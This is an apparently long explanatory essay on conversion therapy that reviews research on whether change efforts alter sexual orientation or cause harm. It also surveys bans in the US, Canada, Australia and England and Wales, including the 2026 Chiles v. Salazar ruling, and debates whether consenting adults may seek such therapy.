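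Alan Chambers, the last president of Exodus, was married to a woman and said openly that he was still attracted to men. In January 2012 he said that 99.9% of the people he had met through this work had not changed their orientation. He was giving an impression rather than a survey result, but he had met many of these people and had good reason to hope for a better figure. Exodus stopped promoting reparative therapy that year. On 19 June 2013 Chambers apologised to gay people for, among other things, "the shame and guilt you felt when your attractions didn't change", in a statement quoted in GoPride's *'Ex-Gay' group apologizes to LGBT community, shuts down* (2013). He also apologised for theories that had stigmatised parents. Hours later Exodus announced that it would close. Its leaders planned a new ministry, which one of them said would not help people "turn from gay to straight", according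 to Christianity Today's *After Exodus* (2013).

Chambers still held his conservative Christian beliefs about sex, but he no longer believed that the treatment worked. The psychiatrists of 1973, by contrast, had stopped considering homosexuality an illness.

### What survives today

Davison and colleagues found no record of anyone currently practising aversion therapy in Britain, but in 2017 Human Rights Watch described Chinese hospitals and clinics that had given gay patients electric shocks. In Britain and the United States, people who want to change someone's orientation now mostly use conversation and prayer. They are usually religious leaders, unlicensed counsellors or relatives, though some are still professionals. In a survey of British mental health professionals published in 2009, 4% said they would try to change a client's orientation, and 17% had helped at least one client who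 wanted to change same-sex desires.

Some ministries left Exodus before it closed because they thought Chambers was conceding too much. In 2012 they helped form the Restored Hope Network, which continued to promise that people could leave homosexuality behind. Other conservative churches have stopped promising to change people's desires and instead ask gay members to remain celibate.

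## Does conversion therapy change orientation, and does it cause harm?

Alan Chambers's impression was that almost nobody he met through Exodus had changed orientation. Researchers have tried to gather better evidence, but many of them recruited mostly people who were unhappy with their treatment, or mostly people who were pleased with it. Their studies suggest that trying to change rarely alters whom people are attracted to, though it more often alters how they behave and what they call themselves. In most surveys, people who have tried to change also report more depression and suicidal thoughts than other gay people. Researchers disagree about how much of this the attempts caused.

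### What a good test would need

Suppose a man called Martin joins a church support group at 30. Five years later he has married a woman and no longer sleeps with men or calls himself gay, but he is still attracted to men. The group's leader could honestly count him as a success because his behaviour and identity have changed, but Kurt Freund, who measured gay men's arousal in Prague, would have counted him as a failure. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which of attraction, behaviour and identity they are measuring, and report each separately.

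Researchers also have to question Martin both before he starts and afterwards. At 35, he may remember being more exclusively gay than he was, because he is proud of how far he has come. If he had left the church angry, he might remember being happier before he joined than he was.

A comparison group matters here, as in studies of wilderness therapy, because people who seek help at their worst often improve anyway. Some people's attractions also shift over the years whatever they do.

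Finally, the sample should include both people who now identify as gay and people who do not, because a survey of gay adults would miss Martin and a survey of ministry members would miss everyone who had given up and left.

No study has met all four conditions. Researchers could come closest by randomly assigning people to change efforts or another kind of help, but nobody has run a clinical trial of change efforts in the past twenty years.

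### The main studies up to 2011

Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder, psychologists in New York, interviewed 202 people who had tried to change, most of them through individual psychotherapy. Treatment averaged 118 sessions over 26 months. In their 2002 paper, 176 people considered the treatment a failure and 26 considered it a success, though some of the 26 meant only that they had learned to control their behaviour. Shidlo and Schroeder first advertised for people whom therapy had harmed and only later invited satisfied clients, so their figures don't measure how often therapy fails. The interviews do show that a person can spend more than two years in therapy and still have the same attractions.

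Robert Spitzer, who had helped remove homosexuality from the list of mental disorders, telephoned 200 people who said they had become more heterosexual and had stayed that way for at least five years. Ex-gay ministries and therapists had referred most of them. In 2003 he reported that most described a change from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual, though few claimed a complete change. Because he interviewed only people who said they had changed, he could not estimate how many people do. He was asking whether anyone did, and he concluded that his participants were probably not all lying or deceiving themselves.

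In 2012 Spitzer wrote to the journal that he had no way of knowing whether participants' accounts were true, and he apologised to gay people who had wasted time on therapy because of his study. The journal never withdrew the paper, though many people call his letter a retraction. The data had not changed, and critics had made the same objection in 2003.

In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research and concluded that none of the studies from 1999 to 2007 was good enough to show whether change efforts worked or were safe. It also thought that people were unlikely to reduce their same-sex attractions this way, and it accepted that some had been harmed, though it could not say how likely harm was. Opponents of conversion therapy often quote the conclusion that change is unlikely, while defenders often quote the one about weak evidence. The two are compatible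 because the task force had no reliable success rate, but it did have many reports of failure and very few convincing reports of change.

Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse, psychologists at evangelical universities, followed people over time, which the earlier researchers had not done. With funding from Exodus, they recruited 98 people from its ministries and questioned them repeatedly for six to seven years. In 2011 they reported results for the 61 people whose outcomes they could classify. Of these, 23% said they had become heterosexual, another 30% were living chastely and no longer thought of themselves as gay, and 20% had given up and embraced a gay identity. Average distress did not rise during the study.

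Exodus counted the first two groups, 53% in total, as successes. But the second group had mainly changed their behaviour and identity, and even people in the first group often still had some attraction to their own sex. If none of the 37 people missing from the results became heterosexual, the 23% falls to 14% of those who started. Some of them may have left because they felt they had changed and no longer needed a ministry, so the true figure could be higher than 14%. Without a comparison group, Jones and Yarhouse also could not show that the ministries caused the changes people reported.

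### Did the suicidal thoughts come first?

The argument about harm has centred on a much better sample, from the Generations study. The polling company Gallup telephoned Americans at random from 2016 to 2018 to find a representative group of lesbian, gay and bisexual adults, and 1,518 completed the questionnaire. About 7% of them, 108 people, said someone had given them treatment to change their orientation. Four in five of the 108 had gone to a religious leader.

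John Blosnich of the University of Southern California, Ilan Meyer of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three colleagues published the results in 2020. They found that 84% of the people who had received such treatment had ever thought about suicide, compared with 73% of the others. After adjusting for abuse and other hardships in childhood, they estimated that the treated group had nearly twice the odds of having had suicidal thoughts. Odds are the number of people who had such thoughts divided by the number who had not, so doubling the odds does not mean that twice as many people had them. The estimate was also imprecise, with a margin of error that ran from almost no difference to more than three and a half times the odds.

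Paul Sullins is a sociologist at the Catholic University of America and the Ruth Institute, a Louisiana group that promotes traditional Christian teaching on sex and the family. He objected that these were lifetime figures, which can include suicidal thoughts that began before any attempt to change orientation. If a boy thinks about killing himself at 14 and first sees a pastor about his sexuality at 16, the pastor did not cause those thoughts. The boy's distress may be the reason his parents took him. *Do Sexual Orientation Change Efforts (SOCE) increase suicidal risk for sexual minorities?* (Sullins, 2024) collects his 2022 paper on the subject and the replies to it.

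In that paper he reanalysed the Generations data using people's ages. Among those who had been through change efforts, he judged that 58 of the 89 who had ever thought about suicide had done so before the efforts, and that 20 of the 42 who had attempted suicide had done so before them. When he corrected for this, the link between change efforts and suicidal behaviour disappeared. On one calculation, people who had been through change efforts had less than half the usual odds of suicidal thoughts afterwards. He concluded that the efforts "may sharply reduce subsequent suicide attempts".

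The difficulty is that the researchers had asked people how old they were when they last received such treatment, but not when they first did. Suppose two men, Tom and Will, both attempted suicide at 17 and, at 19, had their last session with a counsellor who tried to change their orientation. Tom had started seeing his counsellor at 16, and Will at 18. Both would report the ages 17 and 19, so Sullins would class both attempts as coming before the change efforts. He would be right about Will but wrong about Tom, who had already been seeing his counsellor for a year when he attempted suicide.

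This was the main point of *Correcting a False Research Narrative*, the reply by Blosnich, Coulter and colleagues (2023). In most studies that reported an average length, change efforts lasted between two and five years. Allowing for this, Blosnich and colleagues estimated that 13 of the 20 suicide attempts that Sullins had placed before the change efforts might have been misclassified. Nine of the 13 people could already have started treatment by then, and the other four had made a further attempt during or after it. That left seven people who had probably attempted suicide before anyone tried to change them.

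Some of the suicidal behaviour came before the change efforts, so we can't tell from the 2020 figures how much of it the efforts caused. Blosnich and colleagues therefore went too far in that paper when they wrote that such efforts may create suicidal thoughts "as we have shown here". But Sullins lacked the dates he needed to correct them. He later granted that the efforts might typically last about four years and said that his conclusions held even if he assumed six, but an assumed average can't distinguish Tom's case from Will's.

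Sullins's comparison was also lopsided. For people who had been through change efforts, his most favourable calculation counted only suicidal thoughts that began after the last effort, while for everyone else it counted those that began at any age. On average, people in the survey first thought about suicide at about 16, and the change efforts ended at about 18. The calculation therefore left out the most dangerous years for one group but not the other, which by itself could make change efforts look protective.

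He had tried a different approach in Sullins (2022), *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, which asked whether people who had been through change efforts were worse off at the time of the survey. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary on the paper, pointed out that these people were by then about 33 on average. Someone who had tried to kill himself at 19 and had since recovered would count as unharmed. They also objected that Sullins had adjusted for psychological distress. If change efforts make people suicidal, they presumably do so by distressing them, so adjusting for distress would hide the harm the study was looking for.

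Sullins also found support in Shidlo and Schroeder's interviews. Of their 202 participants, 25 had attempted suicide before therapy, 23 during it and 11 afterwards. The interviews could not include people who had died by suicide. But therapy lasted just over two years on average, and nearly as many people attempted suicide in that time as in all the years before it. People may have sought therapy in a crisis, so this doesn't prove that therapy was to blame, but it does make it hard to argue that therapy protected them.

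The psychologist Christopher Rosik raised a separate problem in *A Wake-Up Call for the Field of Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Research* (2022). Gallup had recruited only people who currently identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or something similar. This left out anyone who had become heterosexual, as well as people like Martin, who had dropped the label but still had same-sex attractions. Nobody knows how many such people there are, but if they were happier than those surveyed, the survey would exaggerate the average harm.

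### Following people who were trying to change

Rosik then joined researchers who did not share his views on a study, *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026). Its five authors, one of whom is Yarhouse, include gay and straight, religious and secular, and conservative and liberal researchers from institutions such as Utah State University, Brigham Young University and Wheaton College. They set down their questions and methods in advance so that none of them could later pick the results that suited their side.

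Researchers recruited current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints through newspapers, podcasts, therapy organisations and online groups with varying views. In 2022, 567 people took part, and 322 of them (57%) responded again in 2024. About three-quarters had tried to change their orientation at some time. Only 43 were still trying in 2022 or had stopped within the previous year, and the same was true of just 16 of those 43 in 2024.

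In both years, the researchers asked people how strongly they were attracted to men and to women, on a seven-point scale. They did not ask whether people had changed, which would have invited them to answer as they hoped. Among those who had been trying to change, average attraction to their own sex rose by 0.04 points, while among the others it fell by 0.03. Attraction to the other sex barely moved in either group, and the efforts made no detectable difference to sexual behaviour. The researchers found no sign that trying to change had altered people's orientation on average.

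With so few people, Lefevor and colleagues could have missed a small effect, or a large one in one or two individuals. Most of those trying to change had also started before the study began. Jones and Yarhouse had found that people reported most of their change near the start of their efforts, and the study could not have detected change that had already happened. But if change efforts usually worked, the people still making them should have changed somewhat over two years.

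The results on harm are harder to interpret. In 2022, people who were trying to change scored 9.7 on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, while those who were not scored 6.9. The people trying to change also reported lower well-being and less support from family and friends. Two years later both groups were less depressed, and the gap had narrowed from 2.8 points to 2.0. The groups no longer differed clearly in overall health, and they did not differ in suicidality in either year.

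Lefevor and colleagues think that trying to change one's orientation can make people depressed. Their data are consistent with this, but the people trying to change were already more depressed than the others when the study began, and the researchers had no measurements from before those people started trying. Depressed people may be more likely to try. Those trying to change also went to church more often and accepted their attractions less, and either of those might explain part of the difference in depression.

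The results are also harder to interpret because most of the comparison group, the people who were not trying to change in 2022, had tried earlier in their lives. Any lasting damage from past attempts would therefore be present in both groups. The comparison can't show how either group would have fared if they had never tried.

The question about trying to change was also broad, covering prayer, self-control and avoiding other gay people as well as counselling. The researchers did not record who had gone to an organised programme. Their results apply best to religious adults struggling largely on their own, which is how most people try to change, and much less to a teenager whose parents send him to a therapist.

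### People who say they have changed

Some people do say their attractions have changed, and Sullins has studied two groups of them. *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024) uses answers that a doctoral student had collected by 2011 from men contacted through religious organisations and networks of therapists. It covers the 72 American men who had finished their change efforts. More than eight in ten of them went to a religious service at least weekly. An earlier paper on the same data was retracted, for reasons that Sullins says were unrelated to the quality of the data.

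About a third of the men, 23 of the 72, said they had moved from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual attraction. Eight of the 72 described themselves as simply heterosexual at the end. Among the 23, sex with men fell to the lowest point on the scale, while sex with women hardly increased. Sullins concluded that the efforts had done more to help these men follow their religion's rules about behaviour than to change their attractions. That reading is plausible, though the men were describing their earlier lives from memory.

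Schumm's *A re-analysis of data from Sullins, Rosik, and Santero (2021)* uses the answers of all 125 American men in that survey and reports that some men whose attraction to men had grown stronger still rated the efforts as very helpful. Neither of the two peer reviewers approved the paper. Schumm, a family researcher at Kansas State University, thought the data weakened the case for banning change efforts, but this finding counts against using satisfaction as evidence of success. A man may value a counsellor's company, or the friends he made at a retreat, whatever happens to his desires.

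The newer sample comes from Sullins (2026), *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation*. Counsellors, scholars and support group leaders passed on the invitations, and 183 people answered in 2025. Participants had to say that they used to feel same-sex attraction, have same-sex relationships or identify as gay, and now did so far less or not at all. This rule excluded anyone whose attempts to change had failed. The Generations survey had the opposite gap, because it excluded anyone who had become straight.

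Even in this group, behaviour changed more often than attraction. All 73 people who had once had frequent sex with their own sex now had little or none. Of the people who had once been strongly attracted to their own sex, 88% of the women but only 39% of the men said the attraction was now weak. More than a third of all the men were still strongly attracted to men.

Sullins also compared people who had gone to therapy about their sexuality with people who had changed without therapy. Among men who had once been strongly attracted to men, 17 of 44 in the first group reported a large drop in attraction, against 12 of 22 in the second. Men who had gone specifically to change their attractions were the least likely to report a large drop (8 of 26). These differences could be due to chance, and Sullins suggests that men with more persistent attractions were more likely to seek therapy. He reports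 the opposite pattern for women, with 24 of 25 changing with therapy and 3 of 5 without it, but a group of five is too small for a useful comparison.

Women's attractions seem to shift more often than men's, as other researchers have found. But if some of these women's attractions would have shifted without therapy, their therapists would get credit for a change they didn't cause. The participants also reported large improvements in mood and self-esteem, and very little harm. But people who got what they wanted were likely to say so, and those whom the same therapy had made miserable had probably left the networks that sent out the invitations.

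### What the evidence supports

Efforts to change orientation have a poor record of changing attraction. The best studies either found no average change or found change in a minority of people, with no comparison group. Freund had found much the same decades earlier in men who underwent aversion therapy. Some people who report a change are probably telling the truth, but no researcher has shown that the efforts caused it. Behaviour and identity are easier to change, because a person can decide to stop having sex or to stop using a label. People who offer to change a client's orientation are usually promising to change attraction as well.

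The average harm is less certain. Researchers in the United States, South Korea, Colombia, Canada, New Zealand and Malaysia have found that people who have been through change efforts report more depression, self-injury or suicidal behaviour. But most of these surveys have the same weakness as the survey Blosnich and colleagues used. Distress probably leads some people to try to change, and trying probably makes some of them more distressed, but nobody has yet separated the two effects. Some studies of very religious participants have found no average harm. None of this supports Sullins's suggestion that change efforts prevent suicide.

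The case that coercive forms cause harm is stronger, partly because it depends less on these surveys. Electric shocks and being locked up hurt people, whatever happens to their orientation. Young people who live with their parents also have little chance to refuse. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues asked 245 LGBT young adults about their teenage years. Among those whose parents had tried to change their orientation, 48% had attempted suicide, compared with 22% of those whom nobody had tried to change. The figure was 63% when the parents had also sent them to a therapist or religious leader. The Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, reported in 2020 that those who had undergone conversion therapy were more than twice as likely as those who hadn't to have attempted suicide.

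Neither study establishes which came first, and parents who try to change a child may also reject the child in other ways. But Sullins's own first corrected analysis also found one worse outcome for people who had been through change efforts as minors, who had 2.7 times the usual odds of intending suicide afterwards. People who had been through them as adults had lower odds than usual. Although the result for minors rested on 43 people and was no longer statistically significant once he adjusted differently for childhood abuse and bullying, it is a poor basis for reassuring parents.

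Researchers know little about what current talking treatments do to adults who choose them freely, because most surveys combine these with prayer, retreats and pressure from relatives. They also don't know whether bisexual people fare differently, or how many people have stopped identifying as gay and are content. To find out, they would have to recruit people before treatment, however they identify, and keep track of those who leave. Even a single survey could easily be more informative. If the Generations questionnaire had also asked people how old they were when someone first tried to change their orientation, Blosnich and Sullins would have had much less to disagree about.

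## Which laws ban conversion practices, and how far does free speech limit them?

Legislators acted before researchers agreed on how much harm change efforts cause. In 2012 California banned therapists from trying to change the sexual orientation of patients under 18. By 2026 about half the American states, Canada and most of Australia had bans. Many of these laws now use the wider term "conversion practices" and cover gender identity too. They differ in whom they apply to and in whether someone must have been harmed. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) has put most of the American bans in doubt, at least when states apply them to therapists who use only talk therapy.

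### Licensing rules, crimes and complaint schemes

Most American bans are rules for licensed professionals. A therapist who tries to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of a patient under 18 can lose her licence, but she commits no crime. *LGBTQ Youth* (2026), a list from the advocacy group Movement Advancement Project, showed such bans in 23 states and the District of Columbia in June. The bans don't cover clergy or other people without a state licence, so they leave out much of the practice. Most people in the Generations survey who had received such treatment had gone to a religious leader.

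Since January 2022, conversion therapy has been a crime in Canada, whoever provides it. Anyone who knowingly causes another person to undergo it can go to prison for up to five years, and anyone who advertises or profits from it for up to two. The law protects adults as well as children, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person was harmed. It covers attempts to make a gay person heterosexual but not the reverse.

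The Australian state of Victoria relies more on complaints. Under a law that took effect in 2022, anyone can report a conversion practice to the state's human rights commission. The commission can explain the law to the church or counsellor involved, help the two sides reach an agreement, and investigate serious or repeated cases. A complaint may suit a young man who wants his parents' pastor to leave him alone but doesn't want the pastor imprisoned. Prosecutors can still bring charges when a practice injures someone, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison if the injury is serious.

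On 25 November 2026, the upper house of Tasmania's parliament voted for a conversion practices ban with a similar mixture of measures. The Queenslander's *‘Monumentous day’ as conversion ban to become law* (2026) reports that the state will have a commissioner to prevent and respond to conversion practices, and that government bodies must refer cases to the commissioner. Survivors will be able to receive compensation. It will be a crime to carry out a practice intentionally or to cause injury, including through negligence. The premier supported the law, but his deputy and treasurer voted against it and called it overreach. The lower house had passed it in October and had only a procedural reading left.

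Suppose a 16-year-old girl is attracted to other girls and wishes she were not, and a licensed counsellor and her pastor both offer to help her change. In Colorado in 2025, the counsellor would have broken the law but the pastor would not have. In Canada, both could be prosecuted. In Victoria, both might have to answer to the commission, but they would risk prison only if they injured her.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chiles v. Salazar*

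Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients, some of them minors, only by talking to them. Some clients are content with their orientation and want help with their families. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more comfortable in their bodies, and Chiles wants to help them.

A 2019 Colorado law banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. The ban covered any practice that "attempts … to change an individual's sexual orientation or gender identity", including efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. But counsellors could still offer "acceptance, support, and understanding" to clients exploring their identity, and assist clients undergoing gender transition. Counsellors who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence.

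Chiles sued before the state had acted against her. She asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping Colorado from enforcing the law against her during the case. She limited her case to an as-applied challenge, objecting to one use of the law rather than the whole law. She accepted that Colorado could ban electric shocks and other physical methods, but argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented it from banning a conversation.

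Federal appeals courts had disagreed about this for years. In 2014, the court that covers New Jersey treated talk therapy as speech but still upheld that state's ban under a moderately strict test. In 2020, the court that covers Florida blocked two local bans. In 2022, the court that covers the West Coast upheld Washington State's ban because it considered therapy professional conduct, and in 2024 another appeals court upheld Colorado's for the same reason. If that reasoning were right, Colorado's law would need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, a test called rational-basis review that states nearly always pass.

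On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that approach by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that Chiles only speaks, and that a state cannot turn her words into conduct by calling them a treatment. He compared her to a man whom California had prosecuted for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. California had used a law against disturbing the peace, which mostly concerns conduct, to punish him for his words.

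The eight justices also found viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the law let people argue one side of a question but not the other. Chiles could help a gay boy of 15 who asked for help accepting himself, but not one who asked for help changing. Colorado did not dispute this, and it had also conceded that life coaches, who need no licence, could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give.

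A law that discriminates in this way normally has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Few laws pass. The Court did not decide whether Colorado's does, and sent the case back to the lower courts, where the state could still try to justify the ban. Craig Konnoth, a law professor at the University of Virginia, called the arguments for upholding it "a tough sale" in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026).

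Colorado should have little trouble showing that it has a compelling interest in children's health. Showing that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest is harder, because the state would need evidence that conversation alone harms minors who ask for it, and researchers have gathered very little. The concession about life coaches also weakens Colorado's case, because a judge may ask why the state lets unlicensed people say something so dangerous. Colorado's best answer is probably that a frightened teenager will believe a licensed professional more readily than a life coach.

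### Who should decide what a therapist may say?

Gorsuch asked what Colorado's reasoning would have permitted in the 1950s, when the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. A state could then have banned counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them, on the grounds that such advice was substandard care. Courts that defer to a state whenever it enforces the current medical consensus would probably have upheld that law too. Colorado's lawyer accepted this at the hearing.

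Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that nobody can regulate medicine without favouring some views over others. A state may surely forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, even if it allows the opposite advice. In her view, talk therapy is a medical treatment carried out through speech, and Colorado restricted Chiles's speech only incidentally. Chiles could still write papers in favour of conversion therapy, criticise the law and tell her patients what she thought of it, but she could not carry out the treatment on a child.

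Jackson replied to the 1950s example that legislatures can change a law when medical opinion changes, and that judges can treat a law that departs from medical opinion as a likely attempt at censorship. The second reply does not help, because the imaginary law would have matched the medical opinion of its day. The first has some historical support, because the research and protests that changed psychiatrists' minds took place outside the consulting room, where a law about treatment would not have applied. But the change took 21 years, and during that time the law would have stopped counsellors from giving gay clients advice that most of the profession now considers correct.

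Jackson's dietician example is equally difficult for Gorsuch. He contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove that a professional's substandard care injured her. An anorexic patient who followed bad advice could sue, but only after she had starved. A ban on that advice might well survive strict scrutiny, though, because nobody doubts that starvation harms anorexic patients. So the choice between Gorsuch's rule and Jackson's probably matters most when the evidence of harm is real but incomplete, as it is for talk-based conversion therapy.

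Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with Gorsuch about Colorado's law but thought a less strict test might be right for health care laws that restrict what professionals may say about a subject without favouring either side. With such laws, she reasoned, there is less danger that the government is trying to suppress an idea. She also pointed out that if a conservative state banned therapists from affirming gay or transgender teenagers, that law would face the same objection as Colorado's.

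Jackson doubted that neutral laws of this kind existed. Even a neutral-sounding rule, such as one requiring therapists to serve a client's "best interests", forces the licensing board that enforces it to decide what the therapist should have said. This is a good objection to rules about the goals of therapy, but a weaker one to rules about honesty. Jackson's own dissent gives the example of Kansas, which forbids professionals to guarantee a cure. Such a rule would stop a therapist both from promising to make a boy straight and from promising a transgender girl that transition will end her depression.

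### How courts and states have responded

Other courts soon followed the ruling. In early July, a federal appeals court revived a suit by two counsellors against local bans in Kansas City and Jackson County, Missouri (Gryboski, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*, 2026). At the end of the month, Michigan agreed to stop enforcing its ban (Pluta, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*, 2026). In August, a federal court partly reopened the case of Brian Tingley, a therapist who had lost his challenge to Washington State's ban in 2022 (Christianity Daily, *Washington Therapist’s Case Against Counseling Ban Reopened After Supreme Court Decision*, 2026).

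Many states have few other legal means of restricting conversion therapy. *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (Ex-Gay Watch, 2026) summarises a survey of state laws by Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner in the journal *Laws*. Before the ruling, 30 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had some law on conversion therapy, and 26 of these banned health professionals from providing it. The other four restricted public funding or explicitly allowed the practice. Half of the 30 enforced their laws only through professional licences.

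Some states have tried to write neutral bans. Colorado changed its definition of conversion therapy in June, and California enacted a revision on 26 September. California's law prohibits licensed providers from directing a patient under 18 towards "a predetermined sexual orientation or gender identity outcome" (CalMatters, *SB 934*, 2026), so a therapist may not try to make a gay boy straight or a straight boy gay.

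This wording seems designed for the opening Kagan left, but it may not fit. California exempts counselling that respects a patient's gender identity "as experienced and defined by the patient". Suppose two therapists each see a 14-year-old, born female, who identifies as a boy. One hopes the patient will come to feel comfortable as a girl, and the other hopes the patient will go on living as a boy. If the licensing board disciplines the first and exempts the second, a court may conclude that California has taken a side again. Only two justices signed Kagan's opinion, and under Gorsuch's, strict scrutiny is the general rule even for laws that restrict a subject without favouring a viewpoint. Jackson would presumably vote to uphold a neutral ban, but California would need two more votes.

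A Hawaii bill, Civil Beat's *SB 2869* (2026), would exempt talk therapy that is "pure speech". That would avoid the dispute in *Chiles*, but it would also permit the kind of conversion therapy used by most American therapists who still offer it.

States can also let therapists speak freely and let patients sue them afterwards. Fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that American law has long left unprotected. In 2015 a New Jersey jury found that JONAH, a Jewish organisation that offered to help people overcome homosexuality, had broken the state's consumer fraud law in its claims about its programme. The jury awarded former clients and two of their mothers about $72,000, and JONAH had to close. As in David Molko's suit against the Unification Church, the court could hold an organisation responsible for misleading people without banning anyone from sharing its beliefs. But a fraud suit will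 not stop a therapist who admits that his clients' attractions rarely change.

Malpractice suits do not depend on a false promise, but each patient would have to prove that the therapy caused the harm, a question Blosnich and Sullins could not settle with survey data.

California's legislators considered making this easier. A section they removed in August, shown in the California Legislature's *Sexual orientation or gender identity change efforts* (2026), would have let jurors infer that the therapy caused a former patient's injury if he showed that change efforts can cause such an injury and that his appeared after the therapy, unless the therapist proved otherwise. People treated as children could also have sued until they were 40. The longer deadline was reasonable, since a child may take years to understand what happened. The inference was harder to defend, because depression is common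 among gay teenagers who never see such a therapist. The final act contains neither provision and changes only the licensing rules.

### The draft bill for England and Wales

A British government first promised to ban conversion therapy in 2018. The Cabinet Office's *Conversion Practices Draft Bill* (2026) set out a criminal offence for England and Wales with a maximum sentence of five years. The government published the draft in June for a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament to examine. Ministers still have to introduce a bill before Parliament can pass one. The draft would not apply in Northern Ireland, where Assembly member Eóin Tennyson has proposed a separate ban.

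The offence would be much narrower than Canada's, because prosecutors would have to prove intent, abuse and serious harm. The accused must have meant to cause someone to have or not to have a particular sexual orientation or transgender identity, or to believe that they do. The draft contains no separate defence for a victim's consent. The offence would not apply to health workers unless they acted far below the standard reasonably expected of them.

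To decide whether the conduct was abusive, the court must consider all the circumstances, including whether it involved sexual, violent, threatening or controlling behaviour, or economic, psychological or emotional pressure. The conduct must also have caused serious harm to the victim's health, or distress serious enough to substantially disrupt the victim's daily life.

A father would probably meet all three tests if he kept threatening to throw his gay son out unless the boy saw a pastor every week, and the threats left the boy too distressed to go to school. A vicar who prays once with a parishioner, at the parishioner's request, would not. It is much harder to predict the outcome for a pastor who meets a girl every week for a year and kindly tells her that God will change her if she has enough faith. If she becomes seriously depressed, a jury would have to decide whether he put her under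 emotional pressure and whether that pressure was abuse.

People who want a stronger ban can fairly object that the girl has to become seriously ill before the pastor has committed any crime. People worried about religious freedom can object that "emotional pressure" might describe any frank conversation about sin. The draft also does not require the pastor to have foreseen the harm, so he might commit an offence without knowing it. The danger to ordinary preaching seems small, though, because the draft only covers conduct directed at an individual and intended to change that person.

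Protection orders would partly meet the first objection. A court could make one before any harm had occurred, at the request of the person at risk, the police or a local council. The order could, for instance, forbid a family to take a daughter abroad for treatment. Anyone who broke an order could go to prison for up to two years. In urgent cases, a judge could make an order without first hearing from the family, but would have to give them a hearing as soon as practicable.

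British courts would not apply the test in *Chiles*. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict speech and religious practice to protect health or other people's rights, if the restriction is proportionate. The draft's demanding tests would help the government show that its restrictions are proportionate. They might also help an American state, because a law that covered attempts to change people in either direction and required proof of abuse and serious harm would be easier to defend than Colorado's, under which Chiles could have lost her licence without harming anyone. But such a law would not cover a counsellor who spends two years trying to change a teenager without abusing or seriously harming her.

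## May a consenting adult try to change their own sexual orientation?

Canada's ban on conversion therapy covers adults, but most American bans do not. In Chicago, a therapist can legally help a 40-year-old man try to stop being attracted to men. In Toronto, the therapist would be committing a crime, though the man would not. The arguments against letting him try are good reasons to require therapists to be honest and to let them turn him away, but most are weaker reasons to make helping him a crime. The only one that might justify a ban is harm to other gay people, which would be a much stronger argument if the treatment worked.

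### The case for letting adults try

Suppose Aaron, a 35-year-old accountant and Orthodox Jew, is attracted to men but wants to marry a woman and raise children in his community. He lives alone, and nobody has threatened him. He has read that therapy rarely changes whom people are attracted to, but he wants to try it anyway.

People who would let an adult try argue that the adult will live with the result and so should decide. Christian Research Institute's *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* objects that calling all such therapy unethical "gives an outside party a veto over patients' goals". Adults are also allowed to take other risks, such as joining a trial of a cancer drug that will probably not help them. Sullins points out that doctors offer cosmetic surgery and hair restoration, although wrinkles and baldness are not diseases.

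Aaron also has a religious reason. In 2002 the psychologist Douglas Haldeman, a critic of conversion therapy, wrote that some people find it easier to contemplate changing their orientation than leaving a religious way of life. If a therapist tells Aaron to find a more liberal synagogue, she is asking him to give up what he values more. Haldeman later edited a book against conversion therapy and may have changed his mind, but the point doesn't depend on who made it. Religious people disagree about this. According to Ynetnews' *Dozens of Orthodox rabbis issue ban on gay conversion therapy*, one of the rabbis who signed the ban said that God had created gay people "this way". That might persuade Aaron, but freedom of conscience allows him to disagree with rabbis as well as psychologists.

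His wish not to want men is also a second-order desire. The Jerusalem Post column *Fabulously Observant* describes an Orthodox gay man who acted on a similar wish by asking a doctor for injections to lower his libido so that he could keep religious law. The column reports that the injections worked. On this view, a man who tries to control a desire he disowns is exercising his autonomy, and people who stop him are interfering with it.

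The wish to change one's sexual orientation is not very rare. In the Generations survey of lesbian, gay and bisexual Americans, 10% said they would accept a chance to become completely heterosexual. Far fewer might want therapy, because it usually fails and the survey question assumed the change would work.

### Can anyone choose this freely?

The psychologist Charles Silverstein told a convention of behaviour therapists in 1972 that nobody comes voluntarily to change his orientation. By the time a gay man reached a counsellor, he had heard insults in the playground, talk of sin in church and talk of illness at college, and everyone expected him to want a cure. In *Controlling Desires* (1999), the law professor Cruz largely agreed. He thought that truly voluntary consent was unlikely in such conditions and that nobody could tell whether a particular patient had given it, but he did not think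 this justified a ban.

Silverstein's argument has the same weakness as the deprogrammers' claim about converts, because it would also invalidate the opposite choice. Aaron's upbringing certainly helped shape his wish, but if he decided to leave his community and live with a man, the people he met outside it would have helped shape that decision too.

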